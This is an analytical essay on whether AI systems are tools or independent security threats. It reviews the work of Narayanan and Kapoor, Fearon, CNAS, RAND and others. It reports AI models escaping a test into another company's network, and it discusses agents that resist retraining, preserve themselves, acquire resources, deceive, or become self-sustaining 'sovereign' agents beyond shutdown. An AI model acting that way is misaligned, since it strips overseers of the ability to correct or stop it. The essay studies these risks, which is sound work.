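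The comparison is only as reliable as the reporting behind it. Companies publish reports on misuse because they have teams looking for it, but before 2026 hardly anyone was looking for agents that acted on their own. Cases can also be misclassified, as the Hugging Face intrusion might have been if OpenAI had not come forward.

The record is also very short. People have always wanted to rob and spy on one another, but an AI system can do serious harm by itself only if it can carry out a long series of actions, and few systems could until recently. A low count from the years before such agents existed is therefore weak evidence about the years after. According to Fortune, the UK's AI Security Institute said of one incident affecting users of the code-hosting site GitHub that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

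The record does support a ranking of current priorities. A government with one spare team of investigators should probably assign it to criminals and spies, whether or not AI is a tool.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had stated the tool view most fully a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on what people and institutions do with it over several decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so a normal technology can still be a major one.

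Much of the essay depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change the world around it. An AI system might devise a flawless plan for emptying a bank but have no power over the bank because it can't log in. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will eventually gain power, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make it pursue what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather focus on preventing capable systems from gaining power.

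Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come from ordinary engineering. Developers can give a system access only to what its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. They can make its actions reversible, install circuit breakers that halt it when some measure goes out of bounds, and have people or simpler AI systems monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon start approving them without checking.

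Proponents of the tool framing expect slow adoption to help. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-records company Epic, did well in internal tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue it had in testing but would often lack when a prediction was needed. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

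Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss. They use the word in an unusual sense, to mean that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. They compare misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement today could reveal whether it will happen.

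Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI may be zero because organisations test machines before trusting them. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. A robot that behaved well only while someone was watching would be harder to catch, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

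In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, objected to six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*. Two of these were that control is enough without alignment and that policymakers can give speculative risks a lower priority. His objection to the second is sound. Calling a risk speculative describes how we might learn about it, not how large it is, and an asteroid with a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth deserves a good deal of attention. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't make AI the same kind of thing as earlier technologies.

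Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that Alexander was mostly talking past them. They argued that the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and access to data, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI began to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), which they thought nobody was close to achieving. The footnote matters more now that AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research.

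One study also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that people often give to charity voluntarily, so they can argue that their prediction still holds, but it is then narrower than many readers would have supposed.

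Kapoor and Narayanan concede more in their reply to the 2026 incidents. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during model development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI's hacking skills could improve. They still maintain that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and that an extra pound spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. But they no longer describe control as easy. They say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough.

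The admission about testing is more fundamental than the others, because the 2025 guide held that risks arise when people deploy AI, and the paperclip robot is reassuring only because its owners catch it during tests. In July the trouble happened during a test. The models also got onto the internet without anybody giving them access. A system that is good at hacking can turn capability directly into power, which is the step Narayanan and Kapoor wanted engineers to block. They now accept that hacking is unusual in letting agents take that step autonomously.

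Even so, the distinction between capability and power is probably the essay's most durable idea. Even a far more capable system would still need money, machines and access to do anything. The claims about slow adoption and careful companies are forecasts about how people will behave, and the one about companies has already held up poorly. The essay also explicitly excludes military AI, which matters for security scholars who want to borrow its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have little reason to race each other into accidents, since the damage falls mostly at home. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, though they accept that nuclear weapons did.

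### What even a superintelligence could not do

The political scientist James Fearon addresses the military side in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) very broadly, so that his conclusions cover everything from current models to superintelligence. Unlike most defences of the tool framing, his is meant to hold as AI advances.

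Fearon begins by criticizing the method of some discussions of AGI, which he compares to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. To the suggestion that AGI could hack into a country's nuclear command system, he answers that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. He admits he has no answer if AGI could brainwash the officers instead, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems. If AGI built a perfect missile shield, the enemy could smuggle bombs in, as people smuggle drugs. Fearon says it "would really be something" if AGI could also detect all the smuggling.

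If we may credit AGI with any ability that physics allows, Fearon argues, no policy makes sense except destroying all AI research everywhere. Racing to get it first would be foolish, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He therefore looks for things that no intelligence could do, or would at least find very hard:

- It could not break the laws of physics, for instance by travelling faster than light.
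- It could not foresee a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the detailed information needed to predict the toss.
- It could not say whether a war will break out in a particular year, since too many small and invisible events affect the outcome.
- It could not remove the conflicts of interest that arise whenever many people have to act together. (Economists have proved that no voting rule can meet even a short list of modest conditions.)

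The third of these limits matters most for nuclear war. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads all at once. Suppose this takes a thousand independent steps and each one works 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that they all work is about 37 per cent. Raising each step to 99.99 per cent increases that to about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Real steps aren't independent, and some would have backups, so these figures are only illustrative. But Fearon argues that the attacker couldn't work out the true figure either, because it has no way to rehearse the attack.

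Mutual vulnerability would therefore persist, and so would what Fearon calls the nuclear revolution. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Nuclear weapons would also deter a country that grew enormously rich through AGI. Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so how much a government cares about the outcome can matter as much as its strength.

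He worries more that AGI would give individuals and small groups access to biological and chemical weapons, and perhaps radiological or nuclear ones. If everyone could design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, some of the world's eight billion people would try. He also expects better propaganda to make societies more distrustful and less able to act together. Washington and Beijing might cooperate against such terrorism, as Washington and Moscow once did against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the same biology has so many good uses that policing it would be very hard.

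Two other contributors to the volume raise an obvious objection. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so a government that wrongly expected a rival to achieve a disarming strike might attack first. Miles Brundage fears the same mistake, and also expects rivalry to make companies and countries careless about safety. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, but accepts that mutual fear in a crisis could be dangerous and that efforts to restore deterrence could carry risks too.

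A bigger limitation is that nearly all of his examples concern what one state could do to another with AGI's help. He says he has no considered view on AI entities with their own agency. The limits he describes do apply to such systems, but they also apply to people, who have done a great deal of harm despite their limited ability to predict events. The chapter gives good reason to doubt that AGI would let one great power disarm another, and most of that reasoning should hold for very capable systems. Its practical advice is less certain to last, since isolating a network or hiding a submarine works only until someone finds a way around it.

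### The politics of alarm

Another defence concerns the effects of believing that AI is out of control. In September 2026, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

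Alarm about AI could entrench the leading laboratories. If powerful models are dangerous in themselves, governments have a reason to let only a few trusted companies build them, and the companies already in front are best placed to earn that trust. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this argument against nonproliferation, the effort to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, restricting access mainly concentrates the market and leaves everyone else with weaker defences, though it might help to contain a superintelligence.

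Alarm about AI can also increase rivalry between states. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the tool view, then concludes that it is more critical than ever for the United States and the West to control AI's direction because AI is so unusual. Someone in Beijing could accept every premise and conclude that China should control it.

But states can compete over AI without being alarmed about it. In China's state-run *Global Times*, Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) reports that when journalists asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Trump had just dismissed AI's critics as "very negative forces", so in this case the talk of a race came from someone relatively unworried about losing control. Fear can also lead governments to cooperate.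 The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* calls for "unprecedented cooperation".

The political worry also has no bearing on whether the alarm is justified, since a company can profit from a true warning. The worry is a good reason to look hard at who gains from a proposed remedy, however capable AI becomes, because control over a more powerful technology is worth more. By December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) was urging Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, with the participation of the United States and China. That is compatible with Chatham House's advice in September, since a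 remedy that includes China is much harder to use against it.

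## The case that AI systems are a separate source of danger

Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable AI systems from gaining power, and most people who call AI a danger in its own right would adopt the same precautions. The two sides disagree about what happens if the precautions fail. If AI is a tool, somebody has a faulty product to fix, but if it isn't, a government may face something much more like an adversary, and most of what it knows about handling adversaries won't help.

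### What makes something an instrument

Calling something an instrument implies three things about it:

- Its effects follow the intentions of whoever holds it.
- The holder can correct it.
- It stays where the holder puts it.

Many ordinary dangers fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, also infected machines in several other countries. A pathogen that leaks from a laboratory does not stay contained, and its behavior cannot be corrected. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, listed AI systems with pathogens, computer viruses and radiation as things that one country might release by accident and another suffer from. It recommended shared controls and common contingency plans (CNAS 2018).

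The tool framing can account for all this by treating the leak as an accident. A misaligned agent's failures would be different because they would be connected. Suppose a delivery company tells an AI agent to cut late deliveries over the coming year, but training has left the agent with the goal of keeping the number of recorded late deliveries low. It starts turning away customers in remote villages, which the company never wanted. The managers notice and plan to retrain it. If the agent understands that retraining would push the number back up, it has a reason to prevent the retraining. If it could also run on a computer that the managers can't reach, it has a reason to move there.

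Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay written after the July intrusion, points out that an agent with a long-term objective may try to keep computing power, money and copies of itself because losing them would get in the way of that objective. The agent need not fear death or want freedom to do this.

The argument requires a lot of the agent. It must have an objective that outlasts its current task, understand its situation well enough to foresee the retraining, and be able to do something about it. If the delivery agent's objective covered only today's parcels, next month's retraining would not affect that objective. But companies are working hard to build agents that can handle longer tasks, and doing those tasks well requires much of the same understanding.

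### One system as a tool and as a threat

Researchers writing in 2026 examined a case in which an AI system is first a tool and then a threat. They called the system a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. By their definition, a HACCA could run an entire hacking campaign, over weeks or months, without human supervision. It must also be able to do at least as much as ten experienced hackers could with several months and up to a million dollars, which is roughly the level of a sophisticated criminal gang.

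As a tool, a HACCA fits well into the usual agenda of security studies. Governments would probably adopt it first, because it would be expensive and difficult to build, and criminals would follow as the cost fell. North Korea, which stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, could automate more of its thefts. The researchers ask whether defenders could keep up, and whether an attack might accidentally hit a nuclear command system. They expect governments to show some restraint to avoid escalating by mistake.

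The operators might lose control of the HACCA because it is misaligned, an enemy takes it over, or several agents interact in ways nobody predicted. The restraint that came from a government's fear of escalation would then disappear, because it was never part of the software.

The researchers illustrate this with an invented story set in 2029. A HACCA that American intelligence agencies are testing escapes from its test environment into a classified network. The agencies clean up the network and gradually relax. Months later, Western researchers report a skilful new hacking group and blame the Chinese army, until Chinese researchers report that the group is attacking Chinese companies too. The American analysts recognise the HACCA's methods but can't tell the public. The story isn't evidence that anything like this will happen, but the mistake of blaming China is plausible, and an analyst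 who looks first for a rival government is likely to make it.

The researchers also explain why governments might build hacking systems that are hard to recall. An operator who keeps helping such a system gives investigators a better chance of tracing the attack, so a government that wants to avoid blame has a reason to prefer a system that can manage alone. The desire for a deniable weapon therefore encourages the abilities that would matter most if the operator lost control. The researchers still regard loss of control as more speculative than misuse. They don't expect it from the earliest HACCAs, which would have to keep themselves running while many people tried to shut them down.

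### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

Whether anyone could shut such a system down depends on where it runs. Hyperdimensional distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. An agent is rogue if it does things that no human knows about or has approved. It is sovereign if it pays for its own computing and its weights are no longer stored in any single place where a person could shut it down.

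OpenAI's models went rogue in July but never became sovereign. They reached Hugging Face's network while their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, so as a last resort someone could have cut the power to those machines. An agent could also be sovereign without being rogue if somebody released it deliberately and it obeyed the law, did useful work and paid its bills.

Large models are expensive to run, so an agent operating without human support would need income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines self-sovereign agents as AI systems that can pay to sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. Such an agent might keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared. It could earn money through odd jobs online or through crime, though Hyperdimensional expects competition among agents to push pay for the odd jobs down to subsistence level. Nobody knows how many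 agents could support themselves this way.

A sovereign agent would undermine the attribution argument for the tool framing, which relied on every system having an owner with a switch. It would also be hard to remove. Suppose twenty copies are running in different places and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of finding all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Fearon used the same arithmetic to show why a disarming nuclear strike would probably fail, which was reassuring. Here the defenders are the ones who have to find everything. (Real copies would have weaknesses in common, so finding one would probably help with the next.)

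People could still be responsible. *on the loose* reports meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of sovereign agents. A court could punish them, but that wouldn't bring the agents back.

### Threats, signals and promises

Governments usually handle a dangerous opponent by threatening it, signalling to it or striking a deal with it. These methods assume that the opponent is an agent that can respond to them.

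Deterrence works by making an opponent expect to lose more by attacking than it would gain. Let *b* be what the opponent gains by attacking and *c* what it loses if you destroy it. It expects you to destroy it with probability *p* if it attacks and *q* if it does not. It has a reason to hold back only if (*p* − *q*)*c* is greater than *b*. For foreign governments, *q* is usually close to zero, because nobody plans to destroy them if they don't attack. But a government that discovers a rogue AI agent will probably try to delete it however well it behaves. In that case *p* and *q* are equal, (*p* − *q*)*c* is zero, and the threat of destruction cannot deter the agent. The government may not know *c* either, since an agent with many copies might lose very little when one is deleted.

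Signalling depends on both sides reading an action the same way. When a government puts its bombers on alert, its rival has decades of experience in judging how worried to be. An AI agent trained on human writing might read that signal quite well, but people would find the agent much harder to read. If its attacks stopped for a day, it might be offering a truce, waiting for a better moment or malfunctioning. It could explain itself in English, but a misaligned system would have good reason to say whatever kept people from shutting it down.

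A bargain requires each side to believe that the other will keep its word. Governments can stake money, territory or their reputations on a promise, but AI systems have very little to stake. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that today's systems have no legal personality, so they can't give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility. Parliaments could grant them legal personality, as they did for companies, but a promise would still be doubtful if one copy of a system made it and another had to keep it.

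*On the loose* argues that institutions could remove some of these obstacles. The paper opposes a complete ban on sovereign agents because a ban would push them into crime. It proposes instead that each agent have a permanent identifier. Agents that broke the law would lose their assets and their access to the legitimate economy, while law-abiding ones could go on trading. In effect, the scheme lowers *q*, which gives an agent something to lose by attacking. But it would work only on agents that want to keep running and trading, and nobody has built the identity system yet.

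Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have simulated a crisis of this kind with people playing senior US officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that opened with a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. Participants favoured different responses depending on whom they blamed, and the responses suited to an attack by China were incompatible with those suited to an attack by terrorists or an AI agent. About a week later in game time, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives, which were spreading through the world's networks.

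Many participants thought an effective response to such agents might be nearly impossible. They wanted quicker analysis of AI models and attacks, tougher infrastructure with backup systems, and a plan written in advance. Governments prepare for hurricanes in similar ways, and none of these measures involves threatening or negotiating with the attacker. But the designers had decided how far the agents would already have spread, so the participants' pessimism partly reflects the scenario.

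### How security institutions have made room

A US Senate subcommittee heard about dangers of this kind in March 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony based on a paper by RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, describes what AGI might do:

- produce a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to respond in kind
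- change what makes countries powerful
- help amateurs develop dangerous weapons
- become an independent actor itself
- create instability as nations and companies race to build it

Four of these fit the view of AI as a tool, and the point about national power cites Horowitz's work on adoption. The exception is the possibility of an independent actor, which Mitre and Predd call "artificial entities". It covers an AGI that breaks out onto the internet, acts against its designers' intentions and, in the extreme case, resists attempts to turn it off. The intelligence agencies in the HACCA story were looking for a wonder weapon and lost control of one. In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for paths to such a weapon and also to prepare for contingencies such as loss of control.

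*Superintelligence Strategy*, which appeared the same month, sorts dangers by their source: rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and uncontrolled AI. Its discussion of uncontrolled AI covers people gradually handing over too many decisions, agents released into the world, and AI improving itself too quickly for anyone to keep up. The paper treats uncontrolled AI as seriously as the other two sources, but it is best known for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The proposal makes some sense because an AI project has an owner who can fear sabotage.

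In July 2025, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, in which Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreed threshold for triggering an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and the models might behave differently when tested. Somani and colleagues warned that containment could fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed. They wanted governments to track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI was later slow to notice the July 2026 intrusion, which bore out the concern about detection.

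The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has tried to supply the missing warning signs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method called indications and warning, which intelligence agencies use to spot an attack in preparation. Analysts list in advance the behaviour that would suggest trouble, then record which of it has actually appeared. The list for AI has seven entries: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already appeared in experiments or in real use. They rate the overall danger on this scale:

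| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different real uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work and harm occurs on a large scale |

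Warning should transfer to AI much better than deterrence does, because analysts can track what a system does without knowing whether it keeps promises. But the scale is hard to apply. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it reached another company's live systems, which suggests a higher level. A system that hid its behaviour well would also make the level look lower than it is. Verma (2026) of IST argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's escapes, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

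CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* in the autumn of 2026. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described CNAS's main worry as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a particular task. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, gives a fuller account. According to Hermes, CNAS calls an agent "persistent" if it runs outside human control but still has a fixed goal, and "sovereign" if it pursues its own survival indefinitely. This definition of "sovereign" is narrower than Hyperdimensional's, because it depends on the agent's goal as well as where it runs.

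According to CNAS, a sovereign agent must at least be able to keep itself hosted and change its own directives. More advanced agents would also acquire resources, multiply, coordinate, resist shutdown and improve themselves. CNAS recommends evaluating models for these abilities, making people who release sovereign agents liable for the resulting harm, and setting up a public-private group like the one that fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009. A defender of the tool framing would also suggest liability, though it works best before the agent has left its operator's control.

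Other security specialists take the danger seriously without treating AI as an opponent. Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (CSIS, 2026) traces the Hugging Face intrusion to deep flaws in laboratories' cybersecurity and in AI regulation. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026) criticises how few people treated the intrusion as a scandal, and favours stronger federal oversight.

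### Projected abilities and loose words

An obvious objection to this case is that the most frightening part hasn't happened. Agents have escaped from tests, but none is known to have supported itself for months while people tried to remove it. Hermes quotes CNAS as writing, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." The HACCA researchers suggested that the system they describe might appear between 2028 and 2030. They extrapolated from tests in which the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every seven or eight months, but cautioned that such tests might be a poor guide to real operations.

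Defence ministries routinely plan for weapons that don't exist yet. Progress in AI capabilities has since accelerated. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time for its largely software tasks at about 3.6 months. This is a good reason to expect capable agents sooner, but it isn't evidence of how often they will be misaligned.

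Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. The same reasoning would apply to any sufficiently terrible risk, including a pandemic that someone deliberately starts with AI's help. Projected abilities justify planning, but ranking loss of control above misuse would require some evidence about how likely each is.

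Another complaint is that "agency" can mean almost anything. McCullagh calls "AI agent" a functional label with no legal standing, and Mitre requires an independent actor to have "enough agency" but doesn't specify how much. The AI that wrote the Hermes post judged that it had changed its own directives because it had edited its own job description. This shows how easily a system could meet at least one of CNAS's tests if the test is read generously.

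Security scholars are badly placed to demand a strict definition, though, because they constantly write that Russia wants a buffer zone or that China fears encirclement. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, present the philosopher Christian List's view that corporations and nation-states are best understood as goal-directed agents. If a state can have goals without a single mind of its own, lacking a mind doesn't disqualify an AI system. The useful test is whether treating the system as goal-directed helps to predict what it will do. The comparison is limited because a state, unlike an AI system, is made up of people whom other governments can threaten, persuade or put on trial.

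"Loss of control" is a loose term too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that definitions differ on how intelligent the system must be and whether people could ever regain control. The definition in a bill before the US Senate includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that gives a customer an unauthorised refund. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and may be very costly to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. On this scale, the Hugging Face intrusion was a deviation. If officials use the same phrase for all three, they may raise so many false alarms that people stop listening.

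For now, Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on where people deploy AI systems and what they let those systems do, because researchers don't yet understand the systems' own tendencies well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor give much the same advice. But Stix and colleagues think society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually, even if researchers solve alignment, because a well-aligned system can still break.

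## Shared agency and structural risk as alternatives to both views

Defenders and critics of the tool framing both ask whether an AI system carries out its user's wishes, well or badly, or pursues something that nobody wanted. Other scholars think this question leaves out most of what happens when people and AI systems work together. For example, when an officer approves a computer's suggested target after ten seconds, neither the officer nor the computer has really made the decision alone.

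### Agents that aren't people

Toni Erskine, an international relations theorist at the Australian National University, began a 2024 argument about AI by complaining that her colleagues constantly write about states as actors but rarely explain what makes something an actor. She also objected that their model of an actor, a unified and perfectly rational individual, describes neither people nor states very well, and that they apply the label inconsistently. Many of them long regarded the United Nations and similar bodies as mere instruments of their member states. The field was therefore arguing about instruments and actors well before AI, and few of those involved proposed a test for telling them apart.

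Erskine's test identifies moral agents, meaning anything to which we can reasonably assign duties and blame, however badly it behaves. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on the result. Most adults can do this, imperfectly, but babies can't, although they are human. An organisation qualifies if it has an identity beyond its individual members, a procedure for reaching decisions that some of them may oppose, a way to carry those decisions out, continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states and large companies meet these conditions. The "international community" doesn't, so blaming it for a massacre lets the governments that could have acted avoid responsibility.

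If a company can be a moral agent without feelings or consciousness, the lack of them doesn't by itself disqualify a machine. Erskine thinks present AI isn't a moral agent because it lacks "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise its own programming and to act for reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can search for a target, track it and fire without help, but it can't reconsider whether it should. Until a machine can do that, Erskine says, its plans belong to its engineers and operators, and it is their tool.

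So far this is close to instrumentalism. Erskine departs from it over how such tools affect their users. South Korea's Super aEgis II is a robotic gun turret that can find and track people by itself, but an operator has to enter a password and authorise each shot. If the operator always trusts the turret, the password is no safeguard. Operators come to feel that they are following instructions, and the duty of restraint passes to a machine that can't bear it. Erskine calls this misplaced responsibility. She likes the warning that the turret broadcasts, "Turn back, or we'll shoot!", because the "we" reminds the operator who is doing the shooting.

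Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, apply the argument to decisions to start wars. A government might automate its self-defence, so that a clash between underwater drones sets off a response before any minister hears of it. Or it might keep the decision but rely on AI for predictions and advice. Erskine and Miller worry less about AI escaping human control than about it imitating judgment well enough to tempt leaders into handing over responsibility. In support, they argue that language models only predict the next symbol and can't deliberate. That describes how the models produce text, but it doesn't settle what they can do, since in July OpenAI's models found and used a previously unknown software flaw. The warning doesn't depend on this claim, because a leader can also use an adviser that reasons well to avoid responsibility.

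Erskine's test for moral agency is less useful for judging danger, because an AI system could fail it and still work around every attempt at correction.

### Actants and scripts

In actor-network theory, an approach from the sociology of science and technology, anything that makes a difference to a course of action is an "actant", whether it is a general, a satellite or a spreadsheet. On this view, there is no threshold for agency to look for, because agency lies in the connections between people and things.

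Slavina (2025), in *AI as a Political Artefact*, explains actor-network theory to scholars of international relations. Actor-network theorists use the term "inscriptions" for the assumptions that designers build into objects. In an example Slavina borrows from Lucas Introna, a cash machine is designed for a customer who can see the screen, read it and remember a PIN, so it excludes a blind customer even though nobody at the bank decided to turn that person away. Targeting software also has built-in assumptions, such as how many false alarms to tolerate, and the officer using it may never learn what they are.

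Slavina also points out that actor-network theory can describe how organisations use AI but has trouble explaining why they use it differently. A military command and a diplomatic agency could buy the same software, and the command might use it for speed while the diplomats insisted on time to challenge its advice. The difference depends on what each organisation values, so Slavina wants to combine the theory with constructivism, the school of international relations that explains politics through shared ideas and norms.

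In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) uses the term "distributed agency" for the agency that emerges when soldiers and AI systems make decisions together. Military planners often assign tasks by listing what people and machines each do better. Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between prediction and judgment is a sophisticated version of such a list. Bode objects that combining people and machines creates new weaknesses. For example, people are bad at staying alert while a machine does the work, and stress makes automation bias worse.

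Bode places the ways humans and machines share decisions on a spectrum, from those that leave more to the human to those that leave more to the machine. Governments usually try to stay near the human end by requiring a person "in the loop" to authorise an attack, or by having a person "on the loop" who can only veto one within a limited time. But crews of some air defence systems have only seconds to decide. At a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode called the result "nominal human control", in which people appear to make the decisions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so (Bode 2026, *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*).

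Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that weapons can remain under meaningful human control without a person in the loop. This is plausible in some cases. An officer who sets a defensive gun to cover an empty stretch of sea for an hour may have more control than a reviewer who approves a new target every ten seconds. The example supports the tool framing, but it also supports Bode's point that a human's presence at the last step proves very little.

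### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) reports that the missile killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. American forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources.

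Reporters asked whether AI was to blame for the strike, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed it to people. That seems right about where the mistake started, since The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. But a wrong entry has to get past many people and software systems before it leads to a strike, and scholars of distributed agency want to examine the path it took.

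The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had wrongly labelled the school as a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier. Others missed the note, and the military's computer systems didn't share information. Officers are supposed to check old records against newer satellite imagery, but according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, they apparently didn't do enough of this during the rush of the opening phase. Newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt it.

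The interface may have mattered too. Maven lets staff plan a strike in minutes by clicking, dragging and dropping, when the work used to take hours or days. A designer could slow them down at the right moment, for instance by making the program reject any target without a recent photograph. Language models supplied some of Maven's information, and The Decoder reports that one of them, Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting targets. Even so, AI could have made checking harder by increasing the number of targets. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for more than 60 people.

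The software's effect at Minab is hard to establish. Armies can make this sort of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington blamed outdated maps. To show that automation made the mistake more likely, researchers would need to compare the error rate of strikes planned with Maven to that of similar strikes planned without it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the Iran campaign, which leaves few for comparison.

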